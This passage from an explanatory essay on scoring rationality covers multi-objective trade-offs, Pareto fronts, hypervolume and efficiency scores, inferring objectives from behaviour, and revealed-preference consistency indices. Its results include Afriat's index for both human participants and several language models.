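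The evidence for regularisation is mixed. In Taxi, all five strengths tested gave a smaller average gap than the plain network, but the plain network's results varied widely between runs. In Cliff Walking, two of the five strengths made almost no difference, with gaps of 204.48 and 206.66. Changing the environment had a clearer effect. The gap grew in both tasks as the share of random actions in training rose from 0 to 70 per cent.

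A smaller gap is not necessarily a sign of greater rationality, though Qian and colleagues treat it as one. An agent whose mistakes lose it as much reward in training as in use has a gap of 0, however much it loses. The gap measures how well an agent's losses in training predict its losses in use, and an assessor who wants to know how well the agent acts needs the expected risk itself. The figures for the two tasks also can't be compared, because each task has its own scale of rewards.

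The measure also counts ignorance as irrationality. An agent that expects random steps has good reason to stay away from the edge of a cliff. If the random steps stop without warning, the safest path may be longer than necessary, and the agent incurs a loss for a sensible precaution. Qian and colleagues say they deliberately chose an objective standard, partly because it is hard to examine what a large trained model has learned.

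To calculate the loss, the assessor must know the true value of every action in the environment of use. When these values are unavailable, Qian and colleagues substitute the algorithm's own estimates. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate then has a loss of 0, even if the estimates are badly wrong. They therefore add an allowance for the largest error in any estimate, but that error is usually unknown too.

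### Known workloads and general rankings

If a haulage firm makes 70 per cent of its trips in town and 30 per cent over the mountains, those shares are facts. With the scores for A and B above, A's average is 0.873 and B's is 0.771. If the shares are reversed, B scores higher, by 0.759 to 0.717. An assessor who weights the two kinds of trip equally is not measuring average performance on the trips the firm actually makes.

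The firm's purpose may also determine how to combine the scores. If it wants to save fuel, it should add up the kilometres. An ambulance service that must reach every patient within a set time should count the late arrivals, or look at the worst case.

Next year's trips are unknown, but they are not a matter of choice. Good past results are evidence of how a procedure will do on them only if the future resembles the past in the relevant way. Wolpert imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who design search procedures. Smith's procedures have beaten Jones's on most problems so far. Without some assumption about which problems come next, this record gives no reason to expect Smith's to keep winning.

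Random sampling helps when the firm already has a list of the trips it will make. If the firm draws 100 trips at random and tests a procedure on those, the average ratio score in the sample will be within 0.14 of the average for the whole list at least 96 per cent of the time. This holds for any set of scores between 0 and 1.

A magazine that ranks route planners for all its readers has no single workload to draw from, because its readers make different trips. Somebody has to decide how much each kind of trip counts. The magazine can publish the scores for each kind and add that planner A is better for anyone who gives town trips more than 41.7 per cent of the weight. Readers who know their own trips can then choose the right planner.

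## Weighing several objectives against each other

A haulage firm that only wants short routes has one objective, but many decisions involve several that conflict. In Marwala's example, a steel aircraft would be strong but so heavy that it burned too much fuel, while one made of super-light material would save fuel but might break apart in mid-air. The designer gives strength and fuel use a weighting each, adds the weighted scores and optimises the total. Marwala argues that the choice of weightings is subjective, so the resulting design is too. The ratio score would also be subjective, because the weightings affect both the achieved total and the best possible total.

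Suppose an engineer rates three designs for strength and fuel economy, with higher numbers better for both:

| Design | Strength | Economy |
|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 40 |
| Q | 60 | 75 |
| R | 55 | 60 |

If strength has a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and economy has the rest, the *weighted sum* is

total = w × strength + (1 − w) × economy

This gives 40 + 50w for P and 75 − 15w for Q. P is therefore best when w is above 35/65 ≈ 0.538, and Q is best when it is below. Dividing each total by the highest total gives these ratio scores:

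| Weight on strength | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 0.538 | 1 | 1 | 0.856 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Marwala is right about P and Q, since either can be best. But R is never best, and its score never exceeds 0.856 whatever the weights.

### Dominated designs and the Pareto front

R is never the best choice, because Q is both stronger and more economical. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of options that no other option dominates, which here means P and Q. By a theorem, if every objective has a positive weight, the option with the best weighted sum is always on the front. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026) uses this theorem to compare methods. A procedure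 that returns R when Q is available has therefore made a mistake, whatever the weights.

Whether Q dominates R depends only on which design is better on each objective, so assessors who agree on the ratings must agree that it does. They may still disagree about how R compares with P. R has a higher total than P if the weight on strength is below 0.364, even though R is dominated and P is not.

Marwala describes the front as the set of designs that are optimal under different weights, but this can leave out some designs that are on the front. Suppose a fourth design, S, has a strength of 72 and an economy of 55. None of the others dominates it, so it is on the front. Its total is 55 + 17w, and at every weight at least one of P and Q has a higher total. S comes closest at w = 0.538, where it has 64.2 and P and Q each have 66.9, so its ratio score is 0.959.

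On a graph of economy against strength, the straight line from Q to P passes through an economy of 61 at a strength of 72. S is below this line, where the front bends inwards. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls such options *unsupported* and notes that weighted sums may miss them when the options are separate or the problem is not convex. In a convex problem, each option on the front has some choice of weights that selects it.

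Inward bends also occur in real engineering problems. De Weer and colleagues studied programs that decide where to put material in a structure, with pairs of objectives such as low volume and low maximum stress. They found that a front can consist of pieces from several local fronts, with gaps and inward bends between them, whereas earlier work had often reported smooth, convex fronts.

S may be a sensible choice even though no weighted sum selects it. An airline that bought two P aircraft for every three Q aircraft would have a fleet with an average strength of 72 and an average economy of 61, which is better than S. But whether an aircraft survives a storm depends on its own strength rather than the fleet's average.

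Someone who dislikes large shortfalls could replace the weighted sum with a rule that picks the option with the smallest maximum shortfall. The best available strength is 90 and the best economy is 75. P falls short of these by 0 and 35, Q by 30 and 0, and S by 18 and 20, so the rule picks S. Schäpermeier and Kerschke (2024) point out in *Reinvestigating the R2 Indicator Achieving Pareto Compliance by Integration* that weighting the shortfalls before taking the largest can select any option on the front. Using a weighted sum is therefore a choice in addition to the choice of weights.

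### Limits in place of weights

A weighted sum assumes that a large enough gain on one objective can make up for any loss on another. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, object that an environmental index built this way lets clean air compensate for a loss of drinking water. In Marwala's example, a weighted sum would let fuel savings compensate for an aircraft that breaks apart.

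Engineers often avoid this by optimising one objective and setting limits on the others. De Weer and colleagues describe bridge designers who minimise weight while requiring a certain rigidity and stability. If aviation rules require a strength of at least 70, only P and S qualify. Economy is then the only objective left, so S scores 1 and P scores 40/55 = 0.73, without any need to weight the objectives.

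The limit affects the result as much as a weight would. If the rules require a strength of only 60, Q is the best design and P scores 40/75 = 0.53. Any option on the front is optimal under some set of limits, including options that weighted sums miss. Unlike a weight, a limit may have a basis such as a calculation of the loads an aircraft meets in a storm, but somebody still has to decide how small the risk of failure should be. If a regulator has already decided that, an assessor who uses a different limit is scoring a different problem.

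### How units change the weights

The effect of giving each objective a weight of 0.5 depends on the units, so equal weights are not necessarily neutral. Suppose the economy figures are in passenger-kilometres per litre of fuel. With equal weights, Q beats P by 67.5 to 65. Converting the economy figures to passenger-miles per litre gives 24.9 for P and 46.6 for Q. P then wins by 57.4 to 53.3, although neither aircraft has changed.

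To keep the original result, the engineer would have to multiply the weight on economy by 1.609, the number of kilometres in a mile. The conversion affects only one of the two terms in each total, so it does not cancel as it would with a single objective.

Munda and Nardo explain that the weights in a sum are rates of exchange, because the ratio of two weights determines how much of one objective makes up for losing one unit of the other. In their example, an index of sustainability treats the loss of one percentage point of protected species as equal to a gain of 100 million euros in national income. If the index uses income per person instead, the same exchange in a country of a million people is one percentage point for 100 euros, so the ratio of the weights must fall from 100 million to 100. Someone who set the weights by asking which objective is more important would miss this change,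 because the importance of income doesn't depend on its unit.

A common remedy is to rescale every objective so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1. The units then cancel, but how much each objective counts depends on which options are in the list. Among the four designs, P has rescaled values of 1 for strength and 0 for economy, and Q has 0.14 and 1. With equal weights, Q wins by 0.57 to 0.50. Suppose someone adds a fifth design with a strength of 60 and an economy of 5. Nobody should choose this design, because Q dominates it. But adding it widens the range of economy, which raises P's rescaled economy from 0 to 0.5, and P then wins by 0.75 to 0.57.

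### Scoring each option under its most favourable weights

One way to avoid choosing weights is to let each option use the weights that suit it best. Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes (1978), in *Measuring the efficiency of decision making units*, developed this method, called *data envelopment analysis*, for public bodies whose results have no market price. In a school programme, for example, the results might include arithmetic scores, attitudes towards the community, and the ability to tread water. The efficiency of a school is

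(weighted sum of its results) ÷ (weighted sum of the resources it used)

Each school gets the weights that make its own efficiency as high as possible, provided that no school's efficiency exceeds 1 under the same weights. With only one resource and one result, the weights make no difference. Charnes and colleagues show that the formula then reduces to a standard engineering measure of efficiency, the heat obtained from a given amount of fuel divided by the most heat obtainable from it. This measure has the same form as Marwala's ratio of achieved to optimal value.

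Cherchye, Moesen and colleagues (2008) use the method to compare countries in *‘Benefit of the doubt’ composite indicators*. A country's score is its weighted total divided by the highest total any country gets under the same weights, which are chosen to make that score as high as possible. By this rule, P and Q score 1, S 0.959 and R 0.856. Converting kilometres to miles changes none of these scores, because the most favourable weights adjust to the new units.

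A low score is hard to blame on the choice of weights, since any other weights would give the same score or a lower one. But a low score does not prove a mistake. S scores below 1 only because the method uses weighted sums, and someone who minimises the largest shortfall could reasonably choose S.

A perfect score is weak evidence of good performance when each organisation is scored with the weights that favour it most. *The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) scored 39 organisations on how efficiently they used AI coding tools. Two of its measures covered how well an organisation reused stored text, and the third covered how little it relied on expensive models. Seven organisations got a perfect score under their most favourable weights, but for several of them nearly all the weight was on one measure.

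Cherchye and colleagues reduce this problem by limiting how much each objective can contribute. If everyone concerned agrees that the weight on strength should be between 0.3 and 0.5, the most favourable weight for P is 0.5, and P's score falls from 1 to 0.963.

### Reporting a range of scores

The most favourable weights give only the upper end of an option's range. An assessor can also report the lower end:

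| Design | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.533 | 1 |
| Q | 0.667 | 1 |
| R | 0.611 | 0.856 |
| S | 0.733 | 0.959 |

S has the highest minimum. A buyer who had no idea what the weights should be, and wanted to do reasonably well under all of them, would therefore choose S, even though it is the only design on the front that no weighted sum selects.

The ranges are wide because they include weightings that give strength or economy no value. Restricting the possible weights narrows the ranges. If the people involved agree only that the weight on strength is between 0.6 and 0.9, P scores 1 throughout, so they don't need to agree on an exact weight. Cherchye and colleagues quote James Foster and Amartya Sen's remark that a unique set of weights "is not really necessary to make agreed judgments in many situations."

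*Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021) uses a set of possible weights in a decision about an invasive species. The analysts ask an expert to compare outcomes, and each answer rules out some weights. They then calculate the lowest and highest expected utility under the remaining weights. For a weighted sum, they only need to check the extreme points of this set, because the total is linear in the weights. An assessor who wants the range of a ratio score must also check weights between those points. R's score, for example, peaks at a weight of 0.538, where the best design changes from Q to P.

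### Asking the person who will use the result

If an airline is choosing an aircraft, the engineer can ask the airline how it values strength and economy. Munda and Nardo recommend the *trade-off method*, which never asks how important an objective is. The engineer shows the airline design Q and asks how economical a design with a strength of 90 would have to be for the two to be equally good. Suppose the airline answers 50. Then

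90w + 50(1 − w) = 60w + 75(1 − w)

so w = 25/55 ≈ 0.455. With this weight Q scores 1 and P scores 0.92. With more objectives, the engineer needs one such comparison for each objective after the first.

If the answer reflects a settled preference, the weight is a fact about the airline, and the score is relative to the airline's goals. A passenger with different goals might give an answer that makes P the better design.

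The trade-off method takes more work than asking people directly how important each objective is, but experimental evidence suggests that the direct question is unreliable. When options are rescaled to run from worst to best on each objective, an objective with a wider range should get more weight. For example, price should get more weight in a choice between fares of 100 and 1,000 euros than in a choice between fares of 100 and 110 euros. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments in which people who were asked directly about importance gave weights that did not change with the range.

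The question can also be hard to answer because it describes an unrealistic choice. In *swing weighting*, another common method, people imagine every objective at its worst level and say which one they would most like to raise to its best. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* criticises the extreme combinations this involves and uses more realistic ones. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, lists 12 important mistakes people often make when setting such rates of exchange.

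The engineer can check the answer by asking the airline how much economy a design with a strength of 72 would need to be as good as Q. With a weight of 0.455, it would need 65. If the airline says that 55 is enough, a weighted sum with that weight does not describe its preferences. The airline may have made a mistake, or it may value a balanced design more than a weighted sum allows, in which case the engineer needs another formula.

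Sometimes the airline hasn't decided on an exact weight and might answer the first question with "somewhere between 40 and 60". If the answer is 40, P is as good as Q, and if it is any higher, P is worse. The engineer can therefore recommend Q over P without knowing the exact weight.

### Comparing sets of trade-offs

Some search procedures return a set of designs with different trade-offs and leave the choice to the user, so an assessor has to compare sets. One set is *better* than another if, for every design in the other set, it contains a design that is at least as good on every objective, and the two sets are not equivalent. For example, the set of P and Q is better than the set of Q and R, because Q is in both sets and is at least as good as R on every objective. But neither the set of P and Q nor the set containing only S is better than the other.

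Many researchers have scored each set separately, perhaps with one number for its closeness to the front and another for its variety. Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2003) proved in *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers* that no finite number of such scores can always show whether one set is better than another.

One way to see this is to imagine a continuous line of designs on which every gain in strength reduces economy, so that no design dominates another. A procedure could return any collection of these designs. There are more such collections than there are finite lists of numbers, so two different collections, A and B, each with at least two designs, must get identical scores. Suppose A contains a design that B lacks. A is better than that design alone, because it contains the design and at least one other. If comparing scores ranks A above the single design, it must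 also rank B above it, since A and B have the same scores. But nothing in B is as good as that design on both objectives, so ranking B above it is wrong.

The proof relies on sets of unlimited size. If every set has at most ten designs, for example, one can write all their ratings into the digits of a single number and decode them later. Zitzler and colleagues point out that this number would have little practical use, because it would not show how much better one set is. They also prove that if better options must never get lower scores, comparing even single options requires at least as many scores as there are objectives. With only one score, either P and Q would tie or one would score higher, although neither dominates the other.

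Comparing two sets directly removes this limitation. When higher ratings are better, Zitzler and colleagues find the smallest factor by which one must multiply every rating in the first set for it to match or beat the second. For Q compared with R, the factor is 0.917, because Q would still match R's strength of 55 if its ratings were 8.3 per cent lower. For R compared with Q, it is 75/60 = 1.25. Q is better because its factor is at most 1 and R's is above 1. For P and Q, the factors are 1.875 and 1.5, both above 1, so neither set is better.

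With a single objective, this factor is the ratio of the two values. It also provides a ratio score for a whole set. *The Maximum Hypervolume Set Yields Near-optimal Approximation* (Bringmann and Friedrich, 2010) compares a set with the full Pareto front this way. If a procedure returns P and Q but misses S, someone who wanted S could take Q, but Q's strength would have to be 1.2 times as high to match S. The factor is therefore 1.2, and inverting it gives a score of 0.83.

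This score needs no weights and does not depend on the units used. But it treats a 20 per cent shortfall in strength as equal to a 20 per cent shortfall in economy, and the user may disagree. The assessor also has to know the front, or at least a bound on it.

### Hypervolume and its reference point

The best-known score for a single set of options is its *hypervolume*. With two objectives, each option defines a rectangle on a graph, with one corner at the option and the opposite corner at a *reference point* that is worse on both objectives. The hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting any overlap once. With three objectives, it is the total volume the corresponding boxes cover.

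If the reference point is zero strength and zero economy, P covers an area of 90 × 40 = 3,600. Q adds 60 × 35 = 2,100, for a total of 5,700, and S raises the total to 5,880. R adds nothing because its rectangle lies inside Q's.

As long as the reference point is worse than every option, a better set always has a larger hypervolume. The converse does not hold, since a set with a larger hypervolume may be better or may only offer different trade-offs. Zitzler and colleagues therefore conclude only that it is not worse. Among incomparable sets, the reference point can determine which one wins. The areas for three single designs are:

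| Reference point (strength, economy) | P | Q | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3,600 | 4,500 | 3,960 |
| (50, 0) | 1,600 | 750 | 1,210 |
| (50, 30) | 400 | 450 | 550 |

Which of two sets of options covers more area can depend on the reference point. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) gives an example in which lower values are better. One set contains the two extreme options, (0, 5) and (5, 0), and the other contains the four options between them, (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). With a reference point of (6, 6), the extremes cover an area of 11 and the middle options cover 19. With (11, 11), the extremes cover more, 96 to 94.

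Assessors can agree on a reference point by following a conventional rule, but their agreement does not show that the point is right. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) takes the worst value of each objective among a set of undominated options and sets the reference point beyond it by one tenth of that objective's range. For P, Q and S, this puts the reference point at a strength of 57 and an economy of 36.5. P and Q then each have an area of 115.5 and S, the compromise, has 277.5, so the rule ranks S highest here whatever the user wants.

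The choice matters less when a set has many well-chosen options. Bringmann and Friedrich proved that for two objectives with positive values, a set of *n* options that maximises hypervolume approaches a perfect ratio score as *n* grows. Its shortfall shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n*, which is the best rate that any method of choosing the set can guarantee.

Schäpermeier and Kerschke replace the bad reference point with the best value of each objective, which is often easier to find. For each weight between 0 and 1, they take the option whose largest weighted shortfall from those best values is smallest. They then average that shortfall over all the weights. For the set of P and Q, the average is 8.1. Adding S reduces it to 7.2, whereas adding S would not improve the score under a weighted sum. But averaging over all weights equally is also a choice, and its meaning depends on the units of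 the objectives.

Scoring the whole front can be misleading if the user has already said which trade-offs matter. Tanabe and Li (2023), in *Quality Indicators for Preference-based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization Using a Reference Point*, reviewed 14 measures for procedures that search near a target set by the user. The measures defined the region of interest differently, and the ranking of the procedures depended on the measure.

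### Two equally good flights

In Marwala's example of a tie, a traveller from Johannesburg to Cairo can take a direct British Airways flight or a Lufthansa flight at the same price, and judges the two trips equally good. Either choice scores 1, as with two routes of equal length. Zitzler and colleagues note that a problem with a single objective may have several optimal solutions, but they all have the same value.

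An airline that chose between designs P and Q at random could lose a lot by its own standards, whereas a traveller who breaks a tie like this at random loses nothing. Marwala suggests that the traveller may pick Lufthansa because it sounds better. If the traveller values how the name sounds, the flights were not equally good, and the objective should include that preference. Otherwise, choosing by name is just another way to break the tie.

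### Complexity and the number of inputs

Marwala's remaining trade-off concerns the model a machine uses to make decisions. A model could predict tomorrow's midday temperature using data from the last two days or from many more. Adding inputs of little relevance makes the model needlessly complex and may worsen its predictions. Marwala treats balancing the number of inputs against the complexity of the model as a choice along a front, and therefore as subjective.

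But if the aim is accurate prediction, the forecaster can test different numbers of inputs. Suppose that, on days not used to fit the models, the average error is 2.0 °C for a model that uses the previous two days, 1.6 °C for one that uses five, and 1.9 °C for one that uses thirty. Five days is the best of the three choices for keeping the average error small, provided the test includes enough days to make the differences reliable. The forecaster should then measure that model's error again on a further set of days, to avoid the optimizer's curse.

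Validation doesn't determine which kinds of error matter. A fruit grower may care little about the average error but a great deal about missed frosts, and the thirty-day model might be the best at predicting frosts. Inputs may also cost money, for example if each one needs another sensor. Accuracy and cost are then separate objectives, and the forecaster, like the aircraft designer, needs a rate of exchange between them or a limit on one.

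## Choosing the objective or inferring it from behaviour

An airline can tell an engineer how it values strength and economy, but an assessor may have nobody to ask, or several people who disagree. Suppose a navigation program returns the 110 km route, which scores 0.909 for a driver who wants the shortest one. The program's developer meant it to minimise travel time. The route takes 75 minutes and the quickest takes 60, so it scores 0.80 by the developer's objective. Judging by its past routes, the program seems to choose roads with few junctions. No route has fewer than this one, so it scores 1 by the program's apparent objective.

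The purpose of the assessment usually determines which score to use. A driver deciding whether to buy the program needs the first score, and the firm's engineers need the second to check whether they built what they intended. The apparent objective helps predict the program's next route. It may also be the only objective available when an assessor knows a shopper only from till receipts, or when nobody knows what goal a trained program has.

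### Whether ends can be irrational

Scoring people by their own objectives assumes that those objectives need no justification. David Hume gave the classic argument for this in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. Reason discovers what is true or false. A desire makes no claim about the world, so it is neither true nor false and cannot conflict with reason. Someone who wants to drink from a glass of petrol because they think it is gin has a false belief about what is in the glass, but their desire is not mistaken. Hume accepted that it is therefore not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger.

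Herbert Simon called reason "wholly instrumental" in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983). Economists mostly treat reason the same way. *The Limits of Rationality* describes maximising expected utility as the dominant concept of rationality in economics. This concept places no limit on what a person may value.

Other philosophers hold that some ends are irrational in themselves. *On Being 'Rational' About Norms* (Edwards, 1967) describes a revival of the hope that reason could lead to a system of absolute values, and names Kurt Baier, William Frankena and Paul Taylor among those who shared it. The best-known argument for irrational ends is Derek Parfit's case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures as everyone does, except for those on future Tuesdays. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows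 the agony will be just as bad as on any other day, and that he will mind it when Tuesday comes. He has made no factual mistake and has chosen the right means to his end, yet most people would say something is wrong with his reasoning.

A follower of Hume can reply that the man's desires conflict over time, because on Tuesday he will wish he had chosen differently. This reply explains what is odd about him without criticising any single desire. But people's desires often change, and that alone doesn't show which desire is mistaken. Parfit objects that the man treats pain on a Tuesday differently from pain on any other day, although there is no difference between them that could matter.

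The dispute does not affect how a ratio score is calculated. If the man books the operation that is least painful by his own reckoning, he scores 1 for that objective. An assessor who sides with Parfit can accept that score and still deny that the man is rational. To express the criticism as a lower score, the assessor would have to replace the man's objective with another, such as minimising total pain across all days of the week.

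### An objective for every behaviour

Inferring the objective from behaviour raises a different difficulty, because any behaviour is optimal under some objective. Suppose a driver takes the 200 km route, the longest on the map. If the objective assigns 1 to this route and 0 to all the others, the driver's ratio score is 1/1 = 1. A similar objective can be constructed for any other route the driver might take. An objective that assigns 1 to every route also gives the driver a score of 1, whichever route they choose.

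More observations do not help as long as the objective can vary with the situation. If the driver takes the longest route on Monday and the shortest on Tuesday, an objective that rewards long routes on Mondays and short ones on Tuesdays fits both choices. An assessor who is free to fit any objective will therefore give everyone a perfect score. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) points out that someone can fail to reach an achievable goal without having wanted to fail.

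A score is informative only if some behaviour would lower it, so the assessor has to restrict the objectives allowed. Economists who study consumers usually require that the same objective explain all of a person's purchases, and that a little more of something always make the person better off. These restrictions are enough to expose contradictions without specifying which goods the person should like.

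### Consistency across budgets

Suppose a buyer has 10 euros to spend on fruit each week. In the first week an apple costs 1 euro and a pear costs 2, and the buyer takes 2 apples and 4 pears. In the second week the prices are swapped, and the buyer takes 4 apples and 2 pears. Both baskets cost 10 euros.

In the first week, 4 apples and 2 pears would have cost 8 euros, leaving enough for 2 more apples. The buyer chose 2 apples and 4 pears instead, and so preferred them to 6 apples and 2 pears, which is better than 4 apples and 2 pears because it has more apples. In the second week, 2 apples and 4 pears would have cost 8 euros, leaving enough for 2 more pears, but the buyer chose 4 apples and 2 pears. These choices imply that each basket is better than the other, which no single objective of the allowed kind can explain.

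Contradictions can also involve several purchases, such as when a buyer's choices rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* rules out all of these contradictions. If a chain of purchases ranks basket A at least as high as basket B, the buyer must never have chosen B when A cost less than B.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies this condition if and only if there is a continuous utility function, increasing in the quantity of goods, that each chosen basket maximises among the baskets the buyer could afford. Andrews (2026) stresses in *Revealed Rationality* that the theorem works in both directions. Any buyer who maximises such a function passes the test, and any buyer who passes has met every requirement that maximisation places on those purchases, so no other test of the same data could show that they contradict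 utility maximisation.

### Afriat's efficiency index

Most people contradict themselves at least once over a long series of purchases, so economists also measure how serious the contradictions are. *Afriat's efficiency index*, also known as the critical cost efficiency index, ignores a rejected basket unless it was cheap enough. For a number e between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as evidence against another basket only if that basket cost at most e times the amount spent. The index is the highest e at which the contradictions disappear. (Strictly, it is the limit of such values.)

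In the fruit example, the rejected basket would have cost 8 of the 10 euros both times. With e = 0.9, each purchase still implies a strict preference for the chosen basket, so the two purchases contradict each other. With e = 0.8, the rejected basket costs exactly the reduced budget of 8 euros, so the purchases are consistent with liking both baskets equally. The index is therefore 0.8.

One objective that fits this result is the number of apples multiplied by the number of pears, which gives both baskets a value of 8. At the first week's prices, the cheapest way to get a value of 8 is to buy 4 apples and 2 pears for 8 euros, so the buyer spent 2 euros too much. The same happens in the second week with the baskets swapped.

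An index of 0.8 means that, for some utility function, no purchase could have been more than about 20 per cent cheaper while giving the same utility. For every other allowed function, at least one purchase could have been about 20 per cent cheaper or more. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, endorses this careful wording, which comes from Polisson and Quah (2024), *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*. Many empirical papers would instead say that this buyer wasted 20 per cent of the budget. Echenique objects that waste requires a goal the buyer could have reached more cheaply, and no single utility function accounts for all the purchases.

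The index depends on the budgets as well as on the buyer. If both prices double from one week to the next, no pattern of spending can be inconsistent. Polisson and Quah describe a buyer who takes one unit of each of two goods when both cost 1, and two of each when both cost 2. The buyer spends 2 + 8 = 10 and could have bought the same baskets for 4 + 4 = 8 by swapping the dates, but still counts as perfectly consistent. They defend this result by arguing that the expensive purchase might be for a feast. Researchers often check whether a set of budgets can reveal inconsistency by scoring simulated buyers who choose at random.

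A chooser can also have a high index without thinking carefully. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) notes that consistent shoppers choose as if they were optimising perfectly, without consciously doing so. A program that always splits its money equally between two goods never has to compare baskets, yet it has an index of 1 because its choices maximise the product of the two quantities.

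### Rival indices

Afriat's index depends on how much a shopper's budgets must be reduced to remove the contradictions, so it may barely reflect how often they occur. In Echenique's example, two shoppers, Alice and Bob, each make ten purchases using two opposite sets of tastes. Alice uses the same set nine times out of ten, while Bob alternates between them. Echenique considers Alice much more rational, but both have an index of 0.8.

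The *Houtman–Maks index* distinguishes between them. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) defines it as the largest share of the purchases that a single utility function can explain. Such a function can explain nine of Alice's ten purchases but only five of Bob's, so their indices are 0.9 and 0.5. However, the index counts a contradiction that costs a cent the same as one that costs half the budget.

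The *money pump index* measures what a trader could earn from the contradictions. In the fruit example, the trader buys 4 apples and 2 pears for 8 euros in the first week, and 2 apples and 4 pears for 8 euros in the second. The buyer has shown they will pay 10 euros for each basket, so the trader could make 4 euros on sales of 20 euros, which gives an index of 0.2.

In this example, the money pump index equals the shortfall in Afriat's index, but the two can differ. In another of Echenique's examples, a shopper spends 1 unit of money on each of two occasions, and the rejected baskets cost 0.5 and 0.8. Afriat's index is 0.8, a shortfall of 0.2, because ignoring the more expensive rejected basket is enough to remove the contradiction. The money pump index is (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35.

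*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) adds up the waste over all purchases instead of using only the worst one. If the fruit buyer slightly prefers 2 apples and 4 pears, the first purchase was perfect and only the second was wasteful, since the better basket would have cost 8 euros. The smallest possible waste is therefore about 2 euros out of 20, or 0.1.

De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Relaxed Optimization*, compare prices with the rates at which the buyer would trade one good for another. A perfect buyer who buys some of both goods is willing to trade them at the rate the prices imply. If a pear costs twice as much as an apple, the last pear must be worth two apples to the buyer. Their index measures the largest departure from this rule, and one can also interpret it as a misreading of prices. The fruit buyer's choices would make sense if the buyer thought both fruits cost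 the same, because both baskets contain six pieces of fruit. The true prices differ by a factor of 2, so the index is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

| Index | Fruit buyer | Perfect consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat's efficiency index | 0.8 | 1 |
| Houtman–Maks | 0.5 | 1 |
| Money pump | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total waste | 0.1 | 0 |
| De Clippel and Rozen's index | 0.5 | 0 |

De Clippel and Rozen prove that their index is never smaller than the shortfall in Afriat's index. They also applied both indices to data from an experiment in which 1,182 adults each divided money between two accounts on 25 different budgets. The indices differed on which participant was more rational in about 15 per cent of all pairs.

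### Narrowing the allowed objectives

The choice of allowed utility functions can matter more than the choice of index. Suppose someone buys tickets on a coin toss instead of fruit. A heads ticket costs 1 euro, a tails ticket costs 2, and each pays 1 euro if the coin lands that way. The person spends 10 euros on 2 heads tickets and 4 tails tickets.

If any function that increases with the payouts is allowed, Afriat's index for this single purchase is 1, since the person may like winning on tails. If the functions must be symmetric between heads and tails, the index is 0.8, because 4 heads tickets and 2 tails tickets offer the same chances of each payout and cost 8 euros. If the only function allowed is the average payout, the index is 0.6, because 6 heads tickets have the same average payout and cost 6 euros.

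When only one function is allowed, the index is a ratio score for a given objective, calculated as the lowest possible cost divided by the actual cost. Allowing every possible function gives everyone a score of 1. Consistency tests allow a set of functions between these extremes. Widening the set can raise the score but never lower it, so a report of the score should name the set.

De Clippel and Rozen use this to find out where people depart from a theory. In the experiment with 1,182 adults, each account paid out with a probability of one half, so participants had no reason to care which account paid. Requiring the utility functions to treat the two accounts alike made the participants look noticeably less rational. For about 65 per cent of them, also requiring them to maximise expected utility and dislike risk made almost no further difference. Simulated participants who chose at random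 showed a similar pattern, so this result gives little support to expected utility. The budgets were too simple to test the stricter theory.

### What the tests found for people

*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 people divided money among three possible events at varying prices. Participants knew that one event had a probability of one third, but not how the remaining two thirds was divided between the other two. They had no reason to think either of those two more likely than the other.

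Only 20 of the 154 people, or 13 per cent, were perfectly consistent with any utility function that increases with every payout. None were perfectly consistent with maximising expected utility with equal probabilities. Small departures were much more common than large ones, though, and the share of people with an index above 0.9 depended heavily on the functions allowed:

| Utility functions allowed | Share of people with an index above 0.9 |
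|---|---|
| Expected utility with equal probabilities | 28.6% |
| The better of two less strict theories for each person | 50.0% |
| Any that treat the two uncertain events alike and respect the known probabilities | 68.2% |

One of the less strict theories allows people to dislike unknown probabilities, which many do. Whether this dislike is irrational is disputed, but an assessor who allows only expected utility counts it as irrational. When some probabilities were unknown, people's scores for basic consistency and for expected utility were very similar to those in an otherwise identical experiment where they knew all three probabilities.

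### What the tests found for language models

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, gave similar tasks to four language models. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two accounts with different exchange rates. In one version a random draw determined which account paid out, and in the other the second account belonged to somebody else. Each model completed each version 100 times. The average values of Afriat's index were:

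| | Risk | Sharing with another person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| Averages in studies of people | 0.881 to 0.980 | 0.860 to 0.967 |

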